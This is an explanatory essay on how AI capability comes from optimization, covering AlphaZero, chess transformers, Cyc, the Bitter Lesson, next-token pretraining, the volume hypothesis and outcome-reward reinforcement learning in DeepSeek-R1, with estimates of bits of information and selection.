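DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dispensed with the hand-written evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement learning: a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so as to earn more of it. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Its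 weights start at random values, and training then repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation moves through a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that few earlier simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program adds this estimate to the record of every move on the path.
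2. **Self-play.** The program picks a move at random, with more chance for moves that more simulations went through. It then searches on behalf of the other side, and continues until the game ends.
3. **Scoring.** The rules determine the result: a win, a draw or a loss.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts the network's weights so that its estimates move closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities move closer to the shares of simulations each move received. New games use the new weights.

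The update reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, for positions from the game. Here z is the result of the game, π lists the shares of simulations, and v and p are the network's outputs.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train its neural network. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-written evaluation function. At the end of training it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. One of Stockfish's developers objected that his program had too little memory and a rigid limit of one minute per move. In 2018 DeepMind published a 1,000-game match played under conditions closer to those of a tournament, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

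Most of the optimization behind AlphaZero took place in training, so it could search less during play. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### How much 44 million results can teach

A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million training games therefore carried at most about 70 million bits, or just under nine megabytes. The true amount is lower because results become partly predictable as the players improve. If a game lasts about 90 moves, counting both sides, AlphaZero examined some four billion positions in training and ran about three trillion simulations, or some 45,000 for each bit it could get from the results.

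Game results alone would be a poor training signal. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game, but not how good a move in the middle of a game is. A win, draw or loss provides at most 1.6 bits of information about a game of 90 moves, and a program that learned only from results would give the winner's blunders and best moves equal credit.

The search gives the network a separate training target for every position. For example, the network may favour taking a pawn with the queen, but the simulations show that the queen is trapped three moves later. The search then runs more simulations on a quieter move, and the update trains the network to prefer that move before any search. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can use its 800 simulations on subtler problems. Identifying one move out of 30 can provide up to 4.9 bits of information, nearly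 300 times one position's share of the information in the game's result. Near the end of a game, simulations also reach checkmates that never occur in the game itself, and the search scores them using the rules of chess.

The search adds no information beyond what the rules of chess imply, since someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules alone. It helps because a network can learn only from implications that have been worked out, and the search works out some of them. But the quality of the search results depends on the network's estimates, so a mistake that the network makes consistently can persist in both the search and the network.

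### Imitating a program that searches

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a program could play if it learned from an engine's judgements and did not search. They took ten million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million weights. To choose a move, a trained model rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without working through the possible replies.

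This model reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But against other programs the model's rating was only 2299, while the Stockfish version it learned from scored 2713, a difference that corresponds to odds of about ten to one. The researchers suggest that the model may have rated lower against programs because people resign in lost positions where programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

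When several moves all looked certain to win, the model sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. The researchers therefore had Stockfish, its teacher, check such positions and choose among the top moves. This is a small exception to "no search", but it happens when having a plan matters most.

Most of the optimization went into the teacher, Stockfish 16. It searches during play, and its evaluation network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. The transformer therefore learned from a mixture of human expertise, training and search. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a player much better than the teacher.

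Imitation still required a lot of selection, because training had to find weights that reproduced Stockfish's estimates. The transformer had only those estimates to learn from, whereas a brain scan copies the brain's structure. Each estimate fell into one of 128 ranges, so it could carry up to seven bits. Together the estimates could carry 107 billion bits, about 1,500 times as many as AlphaZero's game results, because Stockfish rated every move and a result gives only the outcome of a whole game.

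The same paper also ran a tournament that measured how much search adds to networks trained by self-play. One entrant was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. These are the tournament ratings:

| Program | How its network learned | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | self-play | 2418 | 2858 |
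| Transformer with 270 million weights | imitation of Stockfish 16 | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | imitation of an earlier Stockfish | none | 2711 |

Searching with 400 simulations per move raised the self-play programs' ratings by more than 400 points. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Self-play can also produce strong players that do not search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that reaches grandmaster level using only its move probabilities, though it was tested directly against a person in only five games, all of which it won.

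### Strong players of one game

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be "general *and* strong". Yudkowsky uses the same two words, but here "general" describes the training method. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero beat a champion shogi program in 90 games out of 100. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi. Training selected each network very strongly for success at a single task.

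DeepMind first developed the method for Go and tuned its search settings there, then reused most of those settings for the other games. Selection on one task can therefore produce a training method that works on several, even though each program it produces is narrow.

A system trained on a broad range of material can also learn some chess. Ruoss and colleagues tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs. That is about 540 points below their transformer, but the language model could also do tasks unrelated to chess, such as writing a letter or explaining a recipe.

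A superhuman program can have surprising weaknesses even in the one game it plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go especially well. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo still evaluated it as safe. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and additional training against the attack did not remove the weakness.

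Self-play trained KataGo to beat versions of itself, which rarely tried anything like this. The weakness could survive, like the circular preferences in Yudkowsky's taxi example, because it rarely made KataGo lose during training. That training was strong enough to make KataGo better than every human player, but it didn't remove a blunder that a good amateur could learn to exploit.

### Cyc

Deep Blue's designers wrote down expert knowledge about chess. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, tried to do the same for everyday life. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stopped finding new ones, which he attributed to a lack of common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down that common sense by hand. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he expected that with enough knowledge the system would begin to learn by itself, reading texts and running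 experiments.

Cyc's developers wrote facts too obvious for an encyclopedia in a logic that a computer could use. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that people must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. A program called an inference engine combines these facts to draw logical conclusions, and a person can inspect the chain of reasoning behind each one. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) concede that a logic rich enough to express anything in English makes such an engine far too slow, although they say Cyc has ways around this.

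In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. It eventually held about 30 million rules and assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That averages roughly 60 per person per working day, at under $7 each.

Cyc did find some paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc, in work for banks, spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. But the promised takeoff never came. Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is much more sympathetic to the project but acknowledges that many who know of it consider it a failure.

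Cyc's problem was more likely that it had no equivalent of a game result than that it was too small. Its developers could check that a new assertion was true and that a conclusion followed from it, but they seem to have had no easy way to measure whether the ten-millionth assertion had made the whole system more capable. As for size, if each of the 30 million assertions held 33 bits, about enough to name two concepts from a list of 100,000, Cyc would have stored about a billion bits, which is Landauer's estimate of what a person retains over a lifetime.

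Cyc is probably the most serious attempt so far to build general ability with little automated selection, so its failure supports the accessible-route argument. But Cyc is only one project, and a more open one, or one less committed to formal logic, might have done better. Cycorp, the company that ran it, was secretive, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be why other researchers did not take up its approach.

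### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation for why hand-written programs lost. He argued that a pattern had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge into a system, which was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then slowed and a method that used more computation eventually overtook theirs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later dropped their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

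Sutton's main reason is that the price of computing falls exponentially. Search and learning can keep improving as computing gets cheaper, but experts can't speed up their rule-writing to match. Hand-written knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computing harder to use. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

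If Sutton is right, the practical ways to build difficult abilities will tend to involve optimization, since search and learning are both forms of it. This comes close to Yudkowsky's accessible-route argument, but it supports "strong" much better than "general". Sutton recommends general methods, but people can use a general method to apply pressure on a single task, as they did with AlphaZero.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learned systems still depend on human ingenuity, only in different places. People designed the structure of successful image classifiers so that the network could recognize an object anywhere in the picture. Learning this from scratch would have taken vastly more computation. People also chose the training data and wrote the labels. One classifier for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed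 limit sign, an error no human makes because stop signs are red. Brooks thought that fixing such errors with ever larger training sets builds in knowledge just as much as programming the system to handle colour would.

The chess record partly supports both of them. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a grid-shaped description of the board, a limit on game length, and random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves. When they replaced the structured description of moves with a plain list, the final strength was almost identical and training was only slightly slower, so human design hardly mattered in that case. But the Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer adapted to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues report that it outperforms their own plainer models of similar size while using less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal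 Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest engine of 2025, as a hybrid that combined classical search and handcrafted evaluation with a neural network.

Sutton claims that general methods win "ultimately", which Nielsen points out could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything AlphaZero's method could have produced with the computers of 1997. If he is right, a method can become practical as computing gets cheaper. The practical way to build a world-champion program in 1997 relied on people to do much of the optimization, and twenty years later automated training could do nearly all of it.

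Brooks's reply weakens Sutton's thesis more than Yudkowsky's, because a capable system still has a strongly optimized history if people provide part of the optimization through their designs and labels. His point about data is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky. Brooks notes that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions, so a better learning method might require much less selection in training. One of his readers replied that a long evolution had prepared the brain to learn.

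Sutton has since become stricter about relying on human knowledge. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people.

### Easier to score than to write down

Nielsen also points out that people write pocket calculators and operating systems by hand rather than training neural networks to do those jobs, and these programs work very well. Human understanding has brought more progress in factoring large numbers than faster computers have. So the Bitter Lesson can't apply to everything computers do.

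Hand-writing seems to work when people can state exactly what a program should do in each case. A calculator's designer can do this for addition, but grandmasters can't do it for chess, because they can recognize a strong move without being able to give a complete rule for finding one. The Deep Blue team put about 8,000 features into its evaluation function, and the program still needed to examine 200 million positions a second. By contrast, any competent student could write a short program to check for checkmate. When expert behaviour is hard to describe but easy to score, it often takes the least work to write a scoring rule and use selection to find the behaviour.

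This is probably the best reason to expect powerful agents to have a history of strong optimization. Such an agent would have to handle far more situations than a chess player, and nobody can write out the right action for each of them. But outside games, it is often hard to write a scoring rule too. Nobody has a rule that reliably scores medical advice or the running of a company, and the results may take years to arrive. Imitation avoids some of this difficulty because it needs only examples of the behaviour, and people have already written down an enormous number of them.

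## Training a model to predict text

Language models learn from this written record. Developers gather web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the stage that uses most of the computing, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody has to write a scoring rule for good prose, because the text supplies the right answer at every position.

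### The loss and the gradient step

The score for one token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Engineers call this score the loss, and lower is better. Suppose a passage begins "The capital of Peru is" and continues with "Lima". A model that gave "Lima" a probability of 1/32 has a loss of five bits, and a model that gave it 1/2 has a loss of one bit. Over a text of T tokens, training tries to reduce the average:

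L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The formula looks like the one for bits of selection, but here the bits measure how much the text surprised the model.

The network computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, then converts these numbers into probabilities. We can use calculus to work out how to change the numbers to reduce the loss. The right token's number should rise in proportion to one minus its probability, and each wrong token's number should fall in proportion to its probability. For example, if the right token is "Lima" and the model gave it 1/32 and "Cusco" 1/4, the upward push on "Lima" is 31/32 and the downward push on "Cusco" is 1/4.

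A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, working back through the network, how a tiny change in each weight would have affected the loss. The software moves each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. In practice, it averages these calculations over many passages before each step, so a change that helps with one passage but harms the others mostly cancels out.

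Engineers call these repeated steps gradient descent. Unlike Dawkins's program, gradient descent doesn't need to try changes at random, because the calculation gives the direction to adjust every weight at once. Small improvements also count, since raising the probability of "Lima" from 1/32 to 1/31 reduces the loss a little.

### Why one score rewards many abilities

Predicting the next token can require almost any kind of knowledge or skill. It requires multiplication after "7,421 × 3,968 =", translation in a bilingual document, and perhaps working out who had the key to the library on the last page of a detective story. A model can reduce its loss quickly by learning spelling and grammar, because they help with nearly every token. Further improvement has to come from facts and skills that help with fewer tokens.

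The developers never have to list these abilities, because the variety of the text determines which ones lower the model's loss. This report earlier left open whether text prediction is one task or thousands. Thousands seems right here, because a model can predict love letters well and chemistry papers badly, and learning chemistry would then lower its average loss. By that test, pretraining is the broadest optimization pressure that engineers have applied to a single system.

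The pressure is uneven across skills, though. Every token counts equally in training, so predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel counts no more than predicting a comma, and a skill that matters in few documents gets little weight. Training also rewards accurate prediction rather than good results in the world, so a model trained on a forum full of bad medical advice reduces its loss by predicting the bad advice.

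### The scale in 2026

Most leading companies no longer publish what goes into their models, but a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence described its models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and released the training data, logs and code. The largest of the six models has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, which a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 80,000 years to finish.

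Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections to the weights. That comes to 2 × 10^24 operations in total, about twice Cotra's figure for a human lifetime and less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Two of the smaller models show why the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of selection. The team trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token. The other has 36 billion weights but uses only about a seventh as many per token as the first, so training it took about a seventh of the computing. It matches the first model or comes within a few points on every benchmark the team reports. A better design can therefore replace a lot of computing, but both models needed the 22 trillion tokens.

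### How much information a token carries

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn from each token of text. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. Identifying one token among that many takes about 16 bits, so a model that knows nothing can learn at most that much from each token. The limit falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. Ord puts it at about three bits for most of training, because the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token fairly well.

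As a check, Ord compared the storage in GPT-4's weights with the length of its training text. He assumed GPT-4 had 10^12 weights of about 30 bits each, or 3 × 10^13 bits in total, and was trained on 10^13 tokens. This gives three bits of storage per token, and he was surprised by how closely this matched his estimate.

The agreement is probably a coincidence. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or the amount of text it trained on, so both numbers are guesses. The 30 bits is also a guess about storage, and a weight can take up 30 bits without holding 30 bits of anything learned. The same check on a model with published figures comes out differently:

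| | GPT-4, on Ord's assumptions | Largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10^12 | 3.8 × 10^11 |
| Pretraining tokens | 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Bits of storage per weight | about 30 | 16 |
| Storage per token | 3 bits | 0.4 bits |

The finished K2-Horizon model can't have kept more than 0.4 bits per token, because its files are too small to hold more. This is consistent with Ord's figure of three bits, which describes how much information the text offers. Much of that information is useless beyond the text it comes from. For example, each digit of a stranger's phone number adds about 3.3 bits to the loss, but no amount of training will make the next stranger's number easier to guess. Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on learning and that a lot of text on the internet has little value.

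Even so, at three bits per token, 15.1 trillion tokens provide 45 trillion bits of information, about 650,000 times the most AlphaZero could have learned from the results of its 44 million games. Pretraining also provides far more information per unit of computing than reinforcement learning on long tasks.

### How rare a trained model is

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model with only 31 million weights. They started from the trained weights, moved away in random directions until the model's predictions changed by a small, fixed amount, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost identically. The chance that randomly chosen starting weights would fall in this region was about one in 10^360,000,000.

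That is 1.2 billion bits, compared with 133 for Dawkins's line of Shakespeare. This figure overstates the bits of selection, because other regions contain different models that predict text equally well, and because the method tends to underestimate volumes. But even if the true figure were thousands of times smaller, the selection would still be very strong. Pythia 31M is also about one twelve-thousandth the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, and it can barely stay on topic for a paragraph.

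### Whether gradient descent matters, or only a low loss

According to the volume hypothesis, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also handle new data well take up most of the space. A network with low loss would then be about as capable even if a builder found it without gradient descent. Gradient descent would matter only because it finds a fit with little compute.

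In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million small networks on each of several two-class problems, such as sorting images. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a network on small batches of examples, and counted how often the trained networks gave each possible set of answers to new examples. They then estimated how often randomly chosen networks that fit the same training data would give those answers. The two frequencies agreed closely, and both were much higher for answers that followed simple rules. The estimate for random networks came from a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, rather than from sampling.

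In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues found networks by "guess-and-check", which picks all the weights at random, tests whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. With very few training examples, the networks found this way did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, later found a fault in the comparison when they repeated it with 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With Chiang's starting weights, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. But these weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the examples, and training practically stopped. With standard starting weights, SGD scored 96.3%, and guess-and-check did not improve.

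Guess-and-check can't go much beyond this size. If each guess at a two-class example were a coin toss, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 tries and fitting 100 about 10^30. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gets further with a method from statistical physics that estimates how many networks have each level of accuracy without drawing them blindly. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and sorted images into ten classes. For the basic network on handwritten digits, random sampling scored 28.5% after 30 training images, and gradient descent scored 58.7%. After 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, but gradient descent stayed ahead in every test.

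The theory is also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved for a simple setting that guess-and-check does worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that a random network that fits the data will do well on new data if a much smaller network could also fit the original data, because the small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways. They add that nobody could feasibly run a learner that picks networks at random like this.

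All of these experiments are tiny by current standards, and none involves a language model. They suggest that a network's design accounts for some, but not all, of what is often credited to gradient descent. They don't support the idea that a builder could use less selection. Guess-and-check, like gradient descent, keeps only networks that fit the data, and it has to reject an astronomical number of candidates to find one, something like 2 to the power of a billion for Pythia 31M.

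### Simulators and the characters they produce

Yudkowsky's thesis is about agents, and it isn't obvious that a base model, which has had pretraining but no reinforcement learning, is one. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that it isn't. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to people who live under those laws. If a user types the opening of a letter from a general to his king, the model will continue as the general, who wants to win the war. If the user then starts the king's reply, the same model will continue as the king. Each character can have goals, but in janus's view the model doesn't share them.

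The pretraining objective gives this view some support. The training text is fixed, so nothing the model predicts during pretraining can change what comes next. AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, changed the position on the board, and training rewarded the moves that led to wins. A model in pretraining can't improve its score by influencing anything. Pretraining therefore seems to apply strong, general optimization pressure without directly rewarding the model for getting results.

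Agents wrote most of the text that the model learns to predict. Working out which orders would win a battle helps the model predict a general's orders, so training can favour the parts of the network that do this planning. Someone can then connect the model to email or a computer terminal and let a character it simulates act. If the character plans well, the outcome is much the same whether the goals belong to the character or to the underlying model.

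Developers now also train models on records of AI agents, rather than relying on novels and letters to show how agents behave. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon team trained its largest model on another 1.9 trillion tokens with the same next-token objective, including records of agents using tools to carry out tasks. A model trained this way has learned how an agent behaves by prediction alone, before any reinforcement learning. So whether training a model to predict text produces an agent depends a lot on what the text contains.

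### Whether a predictor can surpass its sources

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where he also rejected the word "simulators", Yudkowsky argued that a system that learns from human writing is not necessarily limited to the writers' abilities, because predicting a person can be much harder than being that person. Scientists reporting an experiment only have to write down what they saw, but a model that predicts the result before reading it has to work out how the experiment would turn out. His extreme case is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the password that produced it. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Whoever made the page only had to hash the passwords, but a model predicting the passwords would have to reverse the hashes.

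Yudkowsky is right that the loss keeps rewarding improvement far beyond human ability, but training won't necessarily reach that level. The hash example is a particularly bad guide to what training will achieve, because a model that is slightly better at reversing a good hash gets no more passwords right than one that can't reverse it at all. Gradient descent therefore has no partial progress to reinforce, like Dawkins's program when only complete matches count. Experimental results are different, since a model with a rough grasp of chemistry will predict them better than a model with none.

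Language models are better than people at predicting the next token, which is the task they are scored on in pretraining. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people did consistently worse than even fairly small models from the GPT-3 family. But few people practise guessing the next token, so this result is little evidence of how models compare with people in medicine or engineering.

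Chess offers a better test because ratings measure skill at the task itself. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained transformers to predict moves in games between people rated no higher than 1000. When the model nearly always played the move it gave the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1500. They attribute this to weak players making different mistakes, so that the most common move is often a good one, as in a majority vote. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied.

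Voting can remove mistakes, but it probably can't take a model far past the best moves its sources would play. Similarly, Ord thinks that language models in general reach the human range quickly because they can copy people's best techniques, then improve more slowly near the top of that range, where there is less to copy. But a single model can match specialists in hundreds of fields, which no person can do. An agent might not need to exceed the best human at anything to have large effects.

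### Pope's argument about heavier schemes

People who worried about powerful AI in the 2010s often imagined something stranger than a text predictor, such as a program that rewrites its own code. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that researchers had tried many such schemes, and that most hadn't worked very well and had been beaten by plain training. Researchers had trained networks to edit their own weights, and had trained "learned optimizers", which are networks that replace gradient descent in training other networks or themselves. They had also used simulated evolution to design networks, and used language models to rewrite the models' own training data. Pope thought that powerful abilities come mainly from applying simple learning procedures to complex data, so the practical route to advanced AI is less extreme than people feared.

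Pope allowed for exceptions. One item on his list was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. He considered it perhaps the best alignment technique available at the time.

Three years later, he looks right about what drives training, since next-token prediction by gradient descent still took most of the computing for K2-Horizon. He looks less right about data. About ten trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text are synthetic, including worked mathematics, planning exercises and rewritten documents. Training on synthetic text mostly failed in the past, but such text is now a main source of data. A model trained on it also inherits some of the selection behind the systems that produced the text, much as the chess transformer inherited Stockfish's.

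Automated search has also returned, though it has improved training only modestly. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. It shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by about 1% by speeding up part of the training code.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, tried something closer to the outer search that Byrnes thought people would not automate. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 27 billion weights to suggest changes to the design and training of small language models. Fully testing a suggestion requires training a new model from scratch. The researchers calculated that testing all 25,600 suggestions in a typical run would take more than a million hours of processor time and cost over $16 million. They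 therefore had a second language model predict how much each suggestion would help, and tested only some of the most promising ones. Without these real tests, the first model drifted toward suggestions that the second overrated, until the second's predictions were worse than random.

The trained model's suggestions reduced the loss of ordinary next-token models it had not seen in training by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. Suggestions from OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6-sol reduced it by 0.0065. But 39% of the trained model's suggestions increased the loss, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to the largest models.

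These newer schemes change the training recipe or the text, and then train the model with gradient descent as usual. That supports Pope's claim that the route is less exotic than people feared. But Yudkowsky's thesis is about how strong and general the optimization is, and plain pretraining is already extreme on both measures.

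## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. To make models answer correctly more often, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own solutions to problems and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. This is called an outcome reward because it doesn't depend on the steps in between. Each complete attempt is called an episode.

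OpenAI made this kind of training famous in 2024 with its model o1, but published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, with a paper describing its training. The paper also described a simpler version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions.

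### Sampling, checking and comparing

R1-Zero's training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. R1-Zero also earned a reward for using the requested layout.
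3. The software compares each solution with the other 15 for the same problem. A solution's advantage is A = (R − m)/s, where R is its score, m is the group's average score and s is the group's standard deviation.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, with a cap on how far one step can go.

This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. If four of the 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.9, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

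The method does not identify which steps of a solution mattered. If a correct solution includes a false start that the model later abandoned, the update makes the false start more likely too. Over many groups these effects mostly cancel out, because false starts also appear in wrong solutions. R1-Zero had no equivalent of AlphaZero's search, which gave the network a separate target for every move.

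Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, from about 16% to more than 70% with a single try at each problem. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded those habits directly. DeepSeek later estimated that this reinforcement learning cost about $200,000 in rented computing, compared with more than $5 million for the base model.

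### Acquiring the skill by imitation

DeepSeek also used R1 to train six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to reasoning problems, and trained the smaller models to predict them token by token. These models had no reinforcement learning at this stage, yet the one with 32 billion weights solved about 73% of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model solved only 47%.

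As with the chess transformer that imitated Stockfish, selection had already shaped the teacher. The students show that a model can reason well without going through trial and reward itself, but DeepSeek had to produce R1 first.

Copying can take very few examples when the student and the teacher started out as the same model. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) took four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning. They added extra weights equal to less than half a percent of the base model's size, and trained only those weights to match the other model's token probabilities on 100 problems. The copy was about as accurate as the model trained with reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks.

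### How little a correct answer tells the model

An outcome reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit of information, however long the solution. Toby Ord used this limit to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. At these lengths, reinforcement learning provides less than one bit per 10,000 generated tokens, while pretraining provides about three bits per token.

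The information gained per token falls further on long tasks. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, let OpenAI's model o3 use up to 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it generated about a million tokens on each. Training on such tasks would give less than one bit per million tokens. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit a month.

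A result provides a full bit only when the model already succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because most results are then predictable failures. A worked solution, by contrast, is most informative when the model would have been unlikely to find it. Developers could also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few.

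The rewards also carried little information in total. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At 512 solutions per step, that is 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. AlphaZero's game results carried up to 70 million bits. DeepSeek pretrained R1-Zero's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at three bits each contain over eight million times as much information as the rewards. Yet training on the rewards took the model from solving one AIME problem in six to solving most of them.

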